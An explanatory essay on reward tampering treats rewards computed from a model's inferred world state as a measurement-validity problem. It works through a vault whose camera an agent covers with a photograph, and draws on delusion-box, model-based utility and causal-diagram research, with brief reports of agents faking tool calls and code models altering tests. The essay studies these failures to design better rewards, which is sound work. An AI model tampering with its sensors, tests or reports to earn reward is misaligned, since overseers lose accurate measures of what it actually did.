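# Rewarding inferred world states instead of observations: a question of measurement validity

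## Hidden states, sensors and measurements

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize a number called the reward. Designers often compute the reward from sensor data such as camera images or satellite positions. A program that can affect its own sensors may then earn reward by altering the data instead of doing the task. One proposed solution is to reward a model's estimate of the situation that produced the data, but the reward then depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Inferring something unobservable from instrument readings is a measurement problem, and psychologists, statisticians and engineers already have terms for the ways such estimates fail.

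### Agents, rewards and beliefs

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the world is in some *state* at each time step. The *agent* (the learning program) picks an *action*, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. Each state carries a reward, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. What a state includes depends on the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the state for a robot vacuum cleaner could be the positions of the dirt and obstacles in the house, while the state for an agent acting in the wider world could be that of the entire universe.

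The same authors distinguish two kinds of reward. The *intended* reward would encourage the task the designer has in mind, while the *observed* reward is the number the agent receives. The standard model assumes that a designer can make the two agree.

Few agents see the whole state. Those that don't are usually modeled with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation, o. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) defines a POMDP as including a function P(o | s, a), the probability of observing o after the agent takes action a and arrives in state s. The function includes the action because what a camera shows, for example, depends on where the agent points it as well as on what is in the room.

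An agent that cannot see the state can keep a *belief state*, b, which in the simplest case is a probability for every possible state, given everything the agent has done and observed. Bayes' rule revises the belief after each step. In close to the notation of *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration* (2024), the new belief is

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

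The sum on the right updates the old belief to account for the expected effects of the action. The first factor then raises or lowers each state's probability according to how well that state would explain the observation, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one. If the model is correct, the agent can discard the raw history, because the belief summarizes the initial belief and all the past observations. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) calls the belief a "sufficient statistic", a term borrowed from statistics.

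Suppose, for example, there is a 90% chance that a freezer is working and a 10% chance that it has failed. Its thermometer gives a warm reading 5% of the time if the freezer is working and 80% of the time if it has failed. After one warm reading, the weights are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "working" and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for "failed", so the probability of failure rises from 10% to 0.08 / (0.045 + 0.08) = 64%.

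If somebody presses an ice pack against the thermometer bulb, the reading will be cold whether or not the freezer works. Under a model that includes the ice pack, a cold reading is equally probable in both states, so the belief that the freezer works stays at 90%. Under a model that leaves it out, the cold reading counts as evidence that the freezer works, and the belief rises to about 98%. The reading and the rule of inference are the same in both cases, and only the assumed P(o | s, a) differs.

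### Three things to reward

A designer who wants a cold freezer could, on paper, choose among three objectives.

| Objective | Input | In the freezer | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(o), observation-based | the sensor reading | pays for a cold reading | an ice pack earns the reward |
| u(b), state-based | the model's belief about the state | pays for a high probability that the freezer works | the model may be wrong about the reading |
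| u(s), the ideal | the state itself | pays for a working freezer | nobody has the state to feed in |

The usual form of the middle objective is an average, which *Uncertainty Maximization in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) describes as an expectation over the whole state space under the current belief:

$$u(b) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, u(s)$$

If a working freezer is worth 1 and a failed one 0, u(b) is the probability that the freezer works. Calculating u(b) this way requires a belief with labelled entries. But Everitt and colleagues note that a belief state can also be the internal state of a recurrent neural network, which is a long list of unlabelled numbers. Someone then has to supply a *readout*, a small function that turns those numbers into an estimate of what the designer cares about.

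*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody can compute u(s). It calls a variable *latent* for a party that has no immediate access to it, and points out that developers cannot make a training objective depend directly on variables that are latent for them. Whether a variable is latent depends on the date and the observer. The paper's example for the date is Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Observers can differ even when they receive the same data. A drone's laser scanner may stream the same point cloud to the drone's software and to a human supervisor, and only the software may be able to work out the shapes of the objects from it.

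Simulations are a large exception, because the programmer wrote the state and an evaluator can look it up. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) scores an agent's beliefs this way, against a true state that the agent never sees. Outside simulation, the substitute is usually another inference. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tests beliefs about hidden economic conditions, such as "crisis" or "soft landing", against labels derived from later market returns, so its results are only approximate. Direct inspection, such as opening the freezer door, is a better check than inferred labels, but it still produces an observation, and people can inspect only a limited number of cases.

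### Readings and what they are readings of

Social scientists face the same difficulty when they measure attributes such as intelligence or social standing. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) defines a *construct* as the abstract attribute that a researcher wants to measure, and a *measurement model* as the statistical model that links the construct to observable data. An *indicator* is an observable quantity used as evidence about the construct. Income is a common indicator of socioeconomic status, and a researcher who uses it alone assumes, perhaps without noticing, that wealth, education and occupation add no information about it. For a thermometer, the construct is the room's temperature and the indicator is the height of the mercury. P(o | s, a) is also a measurement model, with an extra argument for the agent's action.

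Philosophers of measurement make a distinction close to the one between r(o) and u(b). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* separates an instrument's *indications*, such as digits on a display, from measurement *outcomes*, which are claims about the object. "The mass of object a is 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%" is an outcome, and inferring it from the display requires assumptions about the instrument, the environment and the noise. Different assumptions can turn the same indications into different outcomes, as they did with the ice pack. The philosophers were thinking of balances and questionnaires, so the parallel with rewards is an inference. But *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) makes a similar link explicitly. It treats the reward model used to train chatbots, a network that stands in for human preferences, as a "measurement function" that differs from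 the quantity people care about.

Every measurement has error. Jacobs and Wallach write the simplest case for a person's height:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here h is the true height, the left-hand side is the nth measurement, and the last term is that measurement's error. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (JCGM, 2012) divides this error into *random error*, which varies unpredictably between repeated measurements, and *systematic error*, which stays constant or varies predictably. If a thermometer's readings fluctuate randomly by half a degree, averaging a hundred of them removes most of the random error. Averaging doesn't correct the systematic error of a thermometer on a sunny wall, because the sun heats it and all its readings are too high, even if they agree with each other. According to the *Vocabulary*, the true value can't be known in practice, so the error usually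 can't be known either.

Measurement errors are not always accidental. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of the heights people reported on dating websites. Both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. The people being measured had a stake in the result and could influence it, so this case is closer to a reward problem than measuring with a ruler is.

*Reliability* is the share of the variance in a measure that comes from true differences rather than random error. If the temperatures of the rooms in a building have a variance of 4 and the thermometer's random error has a variance of 1, its reliability is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A common check is to repeat the measurement and see whether the scores agree, which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) calls test-retest reliability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure supports the intended conclusions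 about its construct. The same paper ties random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has a systematic error but can still be perfectly reliable.

*Calibration* is the usual defence against systematic error. JCGM's definition of calibration has two steps. First, somebody compares the instrument's indications with standards whose values are already known, within stated uncertainties. Second, that comparison yields a rule for turning future indications into results. A mercury thermometer can take its calibration from a constant-volume gas thermometer, which works on a different principle, so that the check does not assume the law of thermal expansion that it might help to test. The rule holds for the conditions of the comparison, and Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001), in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*,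 make those conditions one of their main themes. (Machine-learning researchers use the word differently. They call a belief calibrated when events to which it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.)

Instruments also change after calibration. JCGM's entry on instrumental drift defines *drift* as a continuous or incremental change in the indication that comes from changes in the instrument. The indication can change even if the measured quantity has not. For example, a thermometer's reading at a fixed temperature might rise by a tenth of a degree a year. Some instruments fail completely, like the jammed wind gauge in an example by Friedl and colleagues, which shows "no wind" in all weather. An agent that doesn't know about the jam will report a calm day during a gale, while one that does can rely on the other measurements and what it knows of the usual weather.

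*Sensor tampering* can alter the relation between state and reading in the same way. Everitt and colleagues define it as an agent changing that relation beyond its intended range of variation, so merely turning its head does not count. Tampering differs from a fault such as a jammed gauge because the agent causes it and may earn more reward afterwards. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts it as an advantage of scientific work that "nature is honest", meaning that the physical world has no strategy for deceiving the experimenter. Much of measurement practice relies on that assumption. Metrologists do worry about interference, but often about the instrument affecting the quantity being measured. JCGM's vocabulary gives the example of a voltmeter, which can lower the battery voltage it is measuring.

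### A diamond, a camera and a photograph

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a vault that protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. The system searches through sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted footage people would judge to be good. Some of those sequences keep thieves out, but others replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the problem as distinguishing cases where the diamond "actually" remains in the vault from cases where it only appears to.

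A smaller version is enough for most purposes. The state has two values, diamond present and diamond gone. The observation is a camera image that shows a diamond or does not. The agent can guard the diamond, or it can tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The photograph comes from Everitt and colleagues, whose simulated agent can add fake diamonds to its own view, "little pictures" taped to part of the lens. (An agent with complete control over what its reward function receives has built what the literature calls a delusion box.)

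Guarding makes it more likely that the diamond stays. The photograph does nothing for the diamond and makes the image perfect. It also survives a test-retest check, since a camera behind a photograph gives the same picture every time. So r(o) ranks the photograph at least as high as guarding, and higher if a guard sometimes fails. The ideal u(s) ranks guarding first. How u(b) ranks them is open, and the question is for which measurement models, and under which training arrangements,

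$$\mathbb{E}[u(b) \mid \text{guard}] > \mathbb{E}[u(b) \mid \text{photograph}]$$

where the expectation runs over what really happens in the vault. (Strictly, JCGM would not call this measurement, because its vocabulary reserves the word for properties that have a magnitude, and "present or gone" has none. The social sciences use the word more loosely.)

If the model is right about everything, including what a photograph does to a camera, its beliefs are correct on average. With u(b) as the weighted average above, the expected value of u(b) then equals the expected value of u(s) for every action, so guarding scores higher whenever it makes the diamond safer. Problems arise only when the model is wrong somewhere, and such errors can be hard to see. *AID* (2026) points out that computing a state estimate does not show that the data determine the state uniquely. A representation may also predict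 well under one policy but omit information needed after an intervention. For example, a model trained only on footage from guarded vaults could predict that footage very well but contain nothing about photographs.

The training arrangements matter because they produce the model and the readout. Developers can always compute u(b), since b is stored in the machine's memory, but they cannot check it against the diamond when the diamond is latent for them. Whether b is a belief about the diamond or about a picture of one therefore depends on the data they can label, how they train the model, and whether the agent can alter the data or the training in pursuit of reward.

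## Rewarding observations and rewarding inferred states

A delusion box lets an agent alter its own observations; a photograph taped over a camera lens is a crude example. Ring and Orseau (2011) introduce the term in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* and conclude that three of the four kinds of agent they consider would use such a box. The proposal to reward a model's estimate of the world began as a response to results like theirs.

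### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau split the environment in two. An inner environment contains the task and sends out observations. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. At each time step t the agent chooses an ordinary action and also a program, d, for the box to run, so that it receives

$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

where the symbol in brackets is the observation that the inner environment sent. At first the program passes every observation through unchanged. Taping up the photograph amounts to switching to a program that returns "diamond" whatever comes in.

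The agents in this analysis are based on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected utility. They are idealizations that no computer could run, and they differ mainly in what they maximize.

The reinforcement-learning agent maximizes a reward between 0 and 1 that arrives as part of its observation. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and r̄ the reward it expects in a world with a box if it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P, since in every world that has a box the agent can set its reward to 1. Leaving the box alone is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the maximum. The agent therefore starts using the box no later than when

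$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that would earn 0.78 by acting honestly tries to use the box by the time it is 82% sure the box exists, while an agent that would earn only 0.20 tries by the time it is 56% sure.

The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also use the box. The goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when it reaches a goal, but its test for success uses only its observations, so it can program the box to produce the shortest sequence that passes. The prediction-seeking agent earns utility for predicting its next observation correctly, which is very easy when the box always outputs the same thing. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which earns utility by ruling out hypotheses about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because it chose the box's program itself and learns little from the output. Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" supported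 by "arguments", most of which are not formal proofs, and the argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers an ideal version that already knows its environment.

A deluded agent can still be active. The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it sees what is going on around it. Ring and Orseau also consider a world that can alter the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged, because it can give itself the maximum reward as long as it survives. In the vault, such an agent would defend itself and its photograph, but it would defend the diamond only if losing it put them at risk.

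### Utility computed from a model

The reinforcement-learning agent's reward comes from outside, where the agent can intercept it. A designer could instead build a fixed function into the agent and apply it to everything the agent has observed and done. Everitt and colleagues credit Daniel Dewey (2011) with the name for this design, *observation-utility maximization*. It removes the reward signal, but the goal-seeking agent already has a fixed function of roughly this kind and still uses the delusion box. If the function depends only on observations, false observations can produce a high value.

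Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed computing utility in two steps. The agent first uses its interactions with the environment to infer a model of it, then computes utility as a function of that model. Observations matter only as evidence, so an agent that knows about the photograph should gain no utility from it.

The second step requires the designer to say in advance what to look for in a model the agent has not learned yet. Hibbard accepts this requirement and has the designer write specifications, such as "a diamond inside the vault", which the agent matches to structures in the model it learns. The specifications amount to prior assumptions about the environment, so the method fails in arbitrary environments, but Hibbard expects it to work for agents that people design to act in the physical world.

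The problem Hibbard wanted to avoid is also called *wireheading*, after experiments in which rats pressed a bar to send current into the reward centres of their brains. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) uses introspection to explain why a model might prevent it. He writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict, even though he predicts the drug would feel good, because his model of the world also predicts that he would stop valuing his health and his family, which he values now.

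An appendix to Everitt and Hutter (2016), *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short formal version of the argument. It splits the state into an inner state, such as whether the diamond is in the vault, and the condition of the sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, the condition of the sensors drops out when the agent averages over predicted outcomes, so tampering has no value in itself. But the image inside the camera is also part of the world, so "the camera shows a diamond" is a legitimate function of the state, and an agent with that utility function would tape a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera. Everitt and Hutter construct an agent of this sort to show that a utility function can be state-based and still reward tampering, so it has to depend on the right part of the state.

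### The causal path through the sensor

Hibbard argued from two examples, whereas Everitt and colleagues derived general conditions from *causal influence diagrams*. In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes mark the agent's decisions and rewards. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. An agent can therefore have an instrumental goal to influence a variable only if the variable lies on a chain of arrows from a decision to a reward.

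To represent tampering they add a variable for the observation function, which describes how the observation depends on the features of the state that matter for the task:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^{O}_t)$$

In the vault, this variable has two values, "lens clear" and "photograph up". The first action can now reach the next reward by two routes:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

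Guarding the diamond affects the observation through the state, on the left of the diagram, while taping up the photograph affects it through the observation function, on the right. A reward computed from the observation alone can't distinguish the two. This is the basis of Claim 6, that a standard reinforcement-learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. The word "may" is needed because a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. An arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. If the photograph were too blurry to produce a reward, the route would still appear in the diagram, but the agent would gain nothing by using it.

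The definition refers to features that matter for the task because referring to the full state would make it too weak. A camera shows whatever is in front of it, including the photograph, so putting the photograph up changes the camera's relation to the diamond but not its relation to the state of the whole room.

Sharing a sensor between the agent and the reward function gives some protection against tampering. If the agent navigates with the same camera that determines its reward, it can't see where it is going after covering the lens, and it may lose more reward by moving clumsily than it gains by covering the lens. Using separate cameras removes this deterrent. Everitt and colleagues thought in 2021 that most agents were not yet capable of serious tampering. The AI evaluation group METR (2026) has since described agents that tried to replace a test's target with a dummy and found a way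 to fake tool calls in their own transcripts.

Claim 7 shows that a reward function can avoid the tampering problem if it reads the whole history of actions and observations and some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. Such a function can check whether the agent has followed that policy and reward it only while it does. In one of the paper's grid worlds, where the task is to push a diamond into a goal area, this means rewarding the agent for stepping up once, stepping right once and then stopping. The proof is sound but, as Everitt and colleagues say, not much use, because a designer who knows the right policy could simply program it. Designers want a function that rewards success however the agent achieves it.

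Belief-based rewards, their version of Hibbard's proposal, correspond to u(b) and are a more practical candidate. They do not remove the route through the sensor, because beliefs depend on observations. In the paper's combined model the belief state, B, just makes the route one step longer:

$$A_1 \to \Theta^{O}_2 \to O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2$$

So the diagram alone can't show that tampering is pointless. Whether it is depends on what the belief does with a tampered observation, and Everitt and colleagues accept belief-based rewards as a solution only under conditions. (They also need the agent to have no reason to change its predictive model.)

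One condition is that the reward function decodes the belief correctly. Otherwise, the agent may earn reward by getting into belief states that the function decodes wrongly. The other condition is that the belief tracks progress on the task. This is possible only if observations sometimes reveal that progress, because a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarizes. The requirement is stricter when developers train the model to predict future observations, as they often do, because this training encourages the belief to represent the diamond only if the diamond could affect something the agent might observe later.

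The grid world meets this second condition because the damage is reversible. The agent can stick up to four fake diamonds on its view, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. A model that predicts future observations must therefore keep track of the real diamonds, which will reappear when the fakes come off. A vault would also meet the condition if somebody took down the photograph every evening. If the photograph stays up for good and nobody ever opens the door, a model can predict the footage perfectly without representing the diamond.

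### One camera, two actions

To illustrate the conditions with invented numbers, suppose the diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.8 if the agent guards it and 0.4 if the agent spends its time taping up the photograph. A clear camera shows a diamond with probability 0.95 when the vault contains one and 0.10 when it doesn't. Once the photograph is up, the camera always shows a diamond. The agent takes one action, and the camera then produces one image.

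If the reward is 1 for an image of a diamond and 0 otherwise, guarding earns on average

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.78$$

and the photograph earns 1.00. The agent tampers.

Now suppose the reward is the model's probability that the diamond is present, and the model is correct about everything, including the photograph. If the agent guards the diamond, an image of a diamond raises that probability from 0.8 to 0.76/0.78, or 0.974, and an image without one lowers it to 0.04/0.22, or 0.182. The agent gets the first image 78% of the time and the second 22%, so its average reward is 0.80. If the agent tapes up the photograph, the image is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so the probability stays at 0.40. The agent therefore guards the diamond, because guarding gives the higher average reward.

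Suppose instead that the model correctly predicts that the diamond is less safe when the agent spends its time on the photograph, but leaves out the photograph's effect on the camera. An agent can use this faulty model in two ways.

A *planner* works out what each action would lead to before acting, using the model for its predictions. For the photograph, the faulty model predicts an image of a diamond with probability 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44. That image would raise the belief to 0.38/0.44, or 0.864. Otherwise, with probability 0.56, the belief would fall to 0.02/0.56, or 0.036. The planner therefore expects an average of

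$$0.44 \times 0.864 + 0.56 \times 0.036 = 0.40$$

which is the same as before. It compares 0.40 with 0.80 and guards the diamond, even though its model of the camera is wrong.

A *trained policy* tries actions in the real vault without predicting anything. The faulty model scores each action, and the policy becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. Whenever it tries the photograph, the real camera shows a diamond, and the model treats the image as an ordinary one and returns 0.864. Guarding returns 0.80 on average, so the policy learns to tamper, and the diamond's chance of staying in the vault falls by half.

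| Arrangement | Guard | Photograph | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the image | 0.78 | 1.00 | photograph |
| Reward for the belief, correct model | 0.80 | 0.40 | guard |
| Reward for the belief, faulty model, planner | 0.80 | 0.40 | guard |
| Reward for the belief, faulty model, trained policy | 0.80 | 0.864 | photograph |

Using the photograph raises the trained policy's average score by only 0.064, but the sign of this difference is constant. If the policy uses the photograph with probability p, its average score is 0.80 + 0.064p, which rises with every increase in p. The policy has to try the photograph at least occasionally to learn this, whereas a planner rewarded for images could work it out without ever having tried it.

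Improving the camera doesn't help, because a successful deception earns more reward when the model treats the camera as more reliable. If the model's false-alarm rate for the camera were 0.01 instead of 0.10, one image of the photograph would raise the belief to 0.984. With a rate of 0.20, the belief would reach only 0.76, below the 0.80 average for guarding, and the trained policy would go back to guarding. Watching for longer also increases the reward for deception if the model treats errors in successive images as independent. A second image from the original camera then raises the belief from 0.864 to 0.984, while the average for guarding stays at 0.80 however many images arrive.

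### Why planning and training come apart

The planner's result follows from a standard fact about probability: before seeing the evidence, the average of the beliefs one expects to hold afterwards equals the belief one holds now. Write P̂ for the model's probabilities. For any action a and state s,

$$\sum_{o} \hat P(o \mid a)\, \hat P(s \mid o, a) = \hat P(s \mid a)$$

The left factor is the predicted frequency of each observation, and the other factor is the belief that would result from that observation. Since both come from the same model, the observation cancels out of the sum. Merely changing what the camera shows therefore doesn't raise the planner's expected reward, whatever the model assumes about the camera.

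For the trained policy, the world supplies the observations. Its average score is

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, \hat P(s \mid o, a)$$

where P, without the hat, stands for the real frequencies. Nothing cancels unless the real frequencies match the predicted ones. With the photograph up, the model predicts an image of a diamond 44% of the time and the policy gets one 100% of the time. It collects the good news without the bad news that should have balanced it.

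The pseudocode that Everitt and colleagues give for a belief-based agent describes a planner of the safe kind, because the same predictive model generates the future beliefs and defines what they mean. A planner can be unsafe if one model interprets the observations and another makes the predictions that the agent maximizes. For example, suppose a planner has an accurate model of the vault but receives its reward from a separate, older model, which the designers froze so that the agent couldn't interfere with it. The planner can correctly predict that the old model will return 0.864 for the photograph, so it will tape the photograph up on the first day.

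Many AI systems learn by trial and error from scores that a separate program computes. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) gives the example of a model that writes code and receives reward when its code passes a set of tests. The model may sometimes alter the tests to make them pass instead of completing the task. If its developers based the reward on a second model's estimate of whether the code works instead of on the tests, the setup would belong in the last row of the table, and the result would depend on whether that estimate accounted for any changes to the tests.

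Hibbard's 2013 note addresses the objection that his proposal needs an accurate model. He answers that agents with inaccurate models will have much simpler failures than wireheading, just as someone who takes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself in the head. This is a fair point, but the mistake about the pistol hurts the person who makes it, so a learner that survived would have good reason to correct it. The mistake about the photograph raises the score instead. Trial-and-error training will tend to remove errors that lower the score and exploit those that raise it, so a policy may end up relying on the few things its model has wrong.

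The planner guards the diamond because its model gives 0.40 for the photograph, but that number may change if the model keeps learning. Suppose the photograph goes up ten times, perhaps by accident, and the camera shows a diamond every time. The faulty model gave this a probability of 0.44 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 10,000, so something in the model has to change. The updated model could be one in which the photograph affects the camera, or one in which the photograph somehow keeps the diamond safe. A clear camera pointed at a safe diamond would show it ten times in a row with probability 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the footage is hardly evidence against the second explanation. A planner whose model adopted that explanation would start taping up photographs to protect the diamond.

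More footage won't reliably separate the two explanations, since it can always be explained by a camera that works a little better than previously assumed. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a minimal case in which the best action depends on which of two hypotheses is right, but no experiment can provide evidence about which one is, so an agent can never learn what to do. The essay therefore allows only rewards that depend on the observable consequences of the agent's actions, and proves that for any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate. In the vault, the experiment is to open the door. Experiments can also do damage, though. The essay describes a closed box in which an agent shapes scrap metal into paperclips by pulling levers. Opening a shutter lets the agent see the metal, but it also sets the machinery moving chaotically, which ruins the shape.

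### Learning what to value from a corruptible reward

In the vault, the agent is unsure about the state, but its designer knows what to value. Everitt and Hutter apply the same fact about probability to an agent that knows the state but is unsure what to value. In this setting, *value reinforcement learning*, the agent treats its reward as evidence about what to value. A person with a utility function u observes the state s and gives the reward u(s). The agent receives a reward r, which may differ from u(s) if the agent has interfered with the signal. It starts with a probability C(u) for each candidate utility function, and after receiving r it keeps the candidates that would have assigned r to the state.

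Without further restrictions, this is the same as maximizing reward. Every utility function consistent with an observed reward of r assigns exactly r to the state, so the agent's average estimate of the state's utility is also r. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that gives a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that assigns −1 to losing and 1/3 to one that assigns +1. Both assign 0 to a neutral position. The program can lose on purpose and fix its reward signal at 1. Only the second function is consistent with a reward of 1 after a loss, so the program becomes certain that losing is good and obtains a value of 1.

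Their solution is to limit the agent's choice of actions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, allowing for any interference, and let C(r | s) be the probability that the unknown utility function really assigns r to that state. The agent may take an action only if, in every state that it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every } r$$

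Losing on purpose and fixing the signal breaks this rule, since a reward of 1 has probability 1 under B and 1/3 under C. Under any permitted action, the expected posterior over utility functions equals the prior. The program then values losing at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, and tries not to lose, but it can still learn. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look in the fridge shouldn't change anyone's opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering would be like deciding to look in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes.

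Everitt and Hutter tested the rule in a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and twenty states, in which the agent could leave its reward signal alone, invert it, or fix it at its minimum or maximum. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent always fixed it at the maximum. Under most settings, the rule permitted the restricted agent only actions that left the signal alone. To construct C, the agent needed two states in which the signal was certain to be intact. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work. The rule removes only the incentive to tamper, so the agent could still corrupt its reward by accident.

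A check based on this rule could be applied to the trained policy in the vault, although Everitt and Hutter do not discuss that case. The real vault would play the role of B, supplying the frequencies of the images, and the scoring model would play the role of C, interpreting them. A designer could forbid any action after which the image frequencies differ from those the scoring model predicted. The photograph would fail this check because it shows a diamond 100% of the time, while the predicted frequency is 44%. The agent could pass the check with a screen that showed a diamond at random 44% of the time, but the screen would score 0.40 on average, so the agent would gain nothing. When the reward is the probability itself, the same cancellation that protects the planner applies to any tampering that passes the check.

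The check has drawbacks. It needs many trials of the same action, since one image isn't enough to estimate a frequency. It would also rule out some harmless actions. If wiping the lens raised the camera's detection rate from 0.95 to 0.99, guarding with a clean lens would produce an image of a diamond 81% of the time instead of the predicted 78%, and under a strict rule, this would count as tampering.

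### Rewards that are not linear in belief

All these cancellations assume that the reward is a weighted average over the belief, so that a 40% chance of a diamond gives 40% of the reward for a certain diamond. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* shows that replacing an unseen reward with its expected value leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. It also argues that the reward should have this form, because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery between them, and in standard utility theory the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.

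Designers may instead base the reward on an alarm. Suppose the agent earns 1 unless the model's probability that the diamond is present falls below 0.3, which sets off the alarm. Suppose also that the model is correct about everything, including the photograph. If the agent guards the diamond, 22% of the images show no diamond and lower the probability to 0.182, so guarding earns 0.78 on average. If the agent tapes up the photograph, the probability stays at 0.40 and the agent always earns 1. The agent therefore does better by tampering, even though the model isn't deceived, because the photograph blocks evidence that could set off the alarm.

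A high threshold has the opposite effect. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which gives it a reason to produce evidence. If the agent earns 1 only when the belief reaches 0.95, then under a correct model guarding earns 0.78 and the photograph earns nothing. The agent therefore has an incentive to keep the lens clear, but that incentive may be too strong. Suppose the agent could also guard the diamond in the dark, which keeps the diamond safe with probability 0.94 but means the camera can't record anything. The belief would stay at 0.94 and the agent would earn nothing, so it would guard in the light instead, where people can watch but the diamond is less safe. A reward linear in belief would give 0.94 for guarding in the dark and 0.80 for guarding in the light.

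With the faulty model, a high threshold protects the diamond only while the evidence is weak. One image of the photograph brings the belief to 0.864, so a trained policy gets no reward for it under a threshold of 0.95. A second image raises the belief to 0.984, above the threshold. If the agent receives its reward after two images, the photograph yields a reward of 1.00 every time, while guarding, which now needs two good images in a row, yields 0.72.

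## What makes a measurement valid

The faulty vault model gives the photograph a score of 0.864 because it treats the image as evidence about the diamond after the image has stopped depending on the diamond. Psychological tests raise a similar problem, since a questionnaire score is evidence of anxiety only under certain assumptions. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what those assumptions are and how to support them. Their theories of validity are about tests of people, so applying them to a vault is an inference.

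Three cases show where the theories differ. In the first, the camera has a clear view, with the 95% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the worked example. In the second, the photograph is in front of the same camera. In the third, the camera has died, and the model estimates the chance that the diamond is still there from the last good image, the usual rate of theft and a log of what the agent has done since.

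### Networks of predictions

A test designed to predict exam results is easy to check, because its scores can later be compared with the results. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with attributes such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no fully adequate standard of comparison. They argued that such an attribute, or construct, gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect constructs to each other and to observable things. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

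Their example of a growing network is the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury column somewhat because it rose when things felt hotter. It then gave more regular results than touch. Observers agreed on the readings, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later the kinetic theory of heat explained why mercury expands, and by then touch, the original standard, counted for very little.

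In the vault, the network would include laws such as "a diamond stays put unless somebody moves it" and "a diamond in front of a clear lens appears in the image". It predicts that the diamond will disappear from the image when a curator takes it out for cleaning. The clear camera passes this test, but the camera behind the photograph fails it if somebody runs the test after the photograph goes up. The estimate from history can pass other tests, such as a comparison with what people find when they open the door. Cronbach and Meehl allow a long chain of inference between a construct and the observations. They point out that physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room, although no single procedure measures both.

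A prediction can fail because the test does not measure the construct, because the theoretical network is mistaken, or because the experiment was a bad one, and the failure alone does not show which. An investigator who trusts the test may revise the network, as the planner does when it concludes that photographs keep diamonds safe. Cronbach and Meehl permit such revisions but require fresh data to check them. A later article, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, proposes separating the evaluation of a theory from the validation of a test. In the vault, that would mean asking separately whether photographs protect diamonds and whether the camera can show what is behind one.

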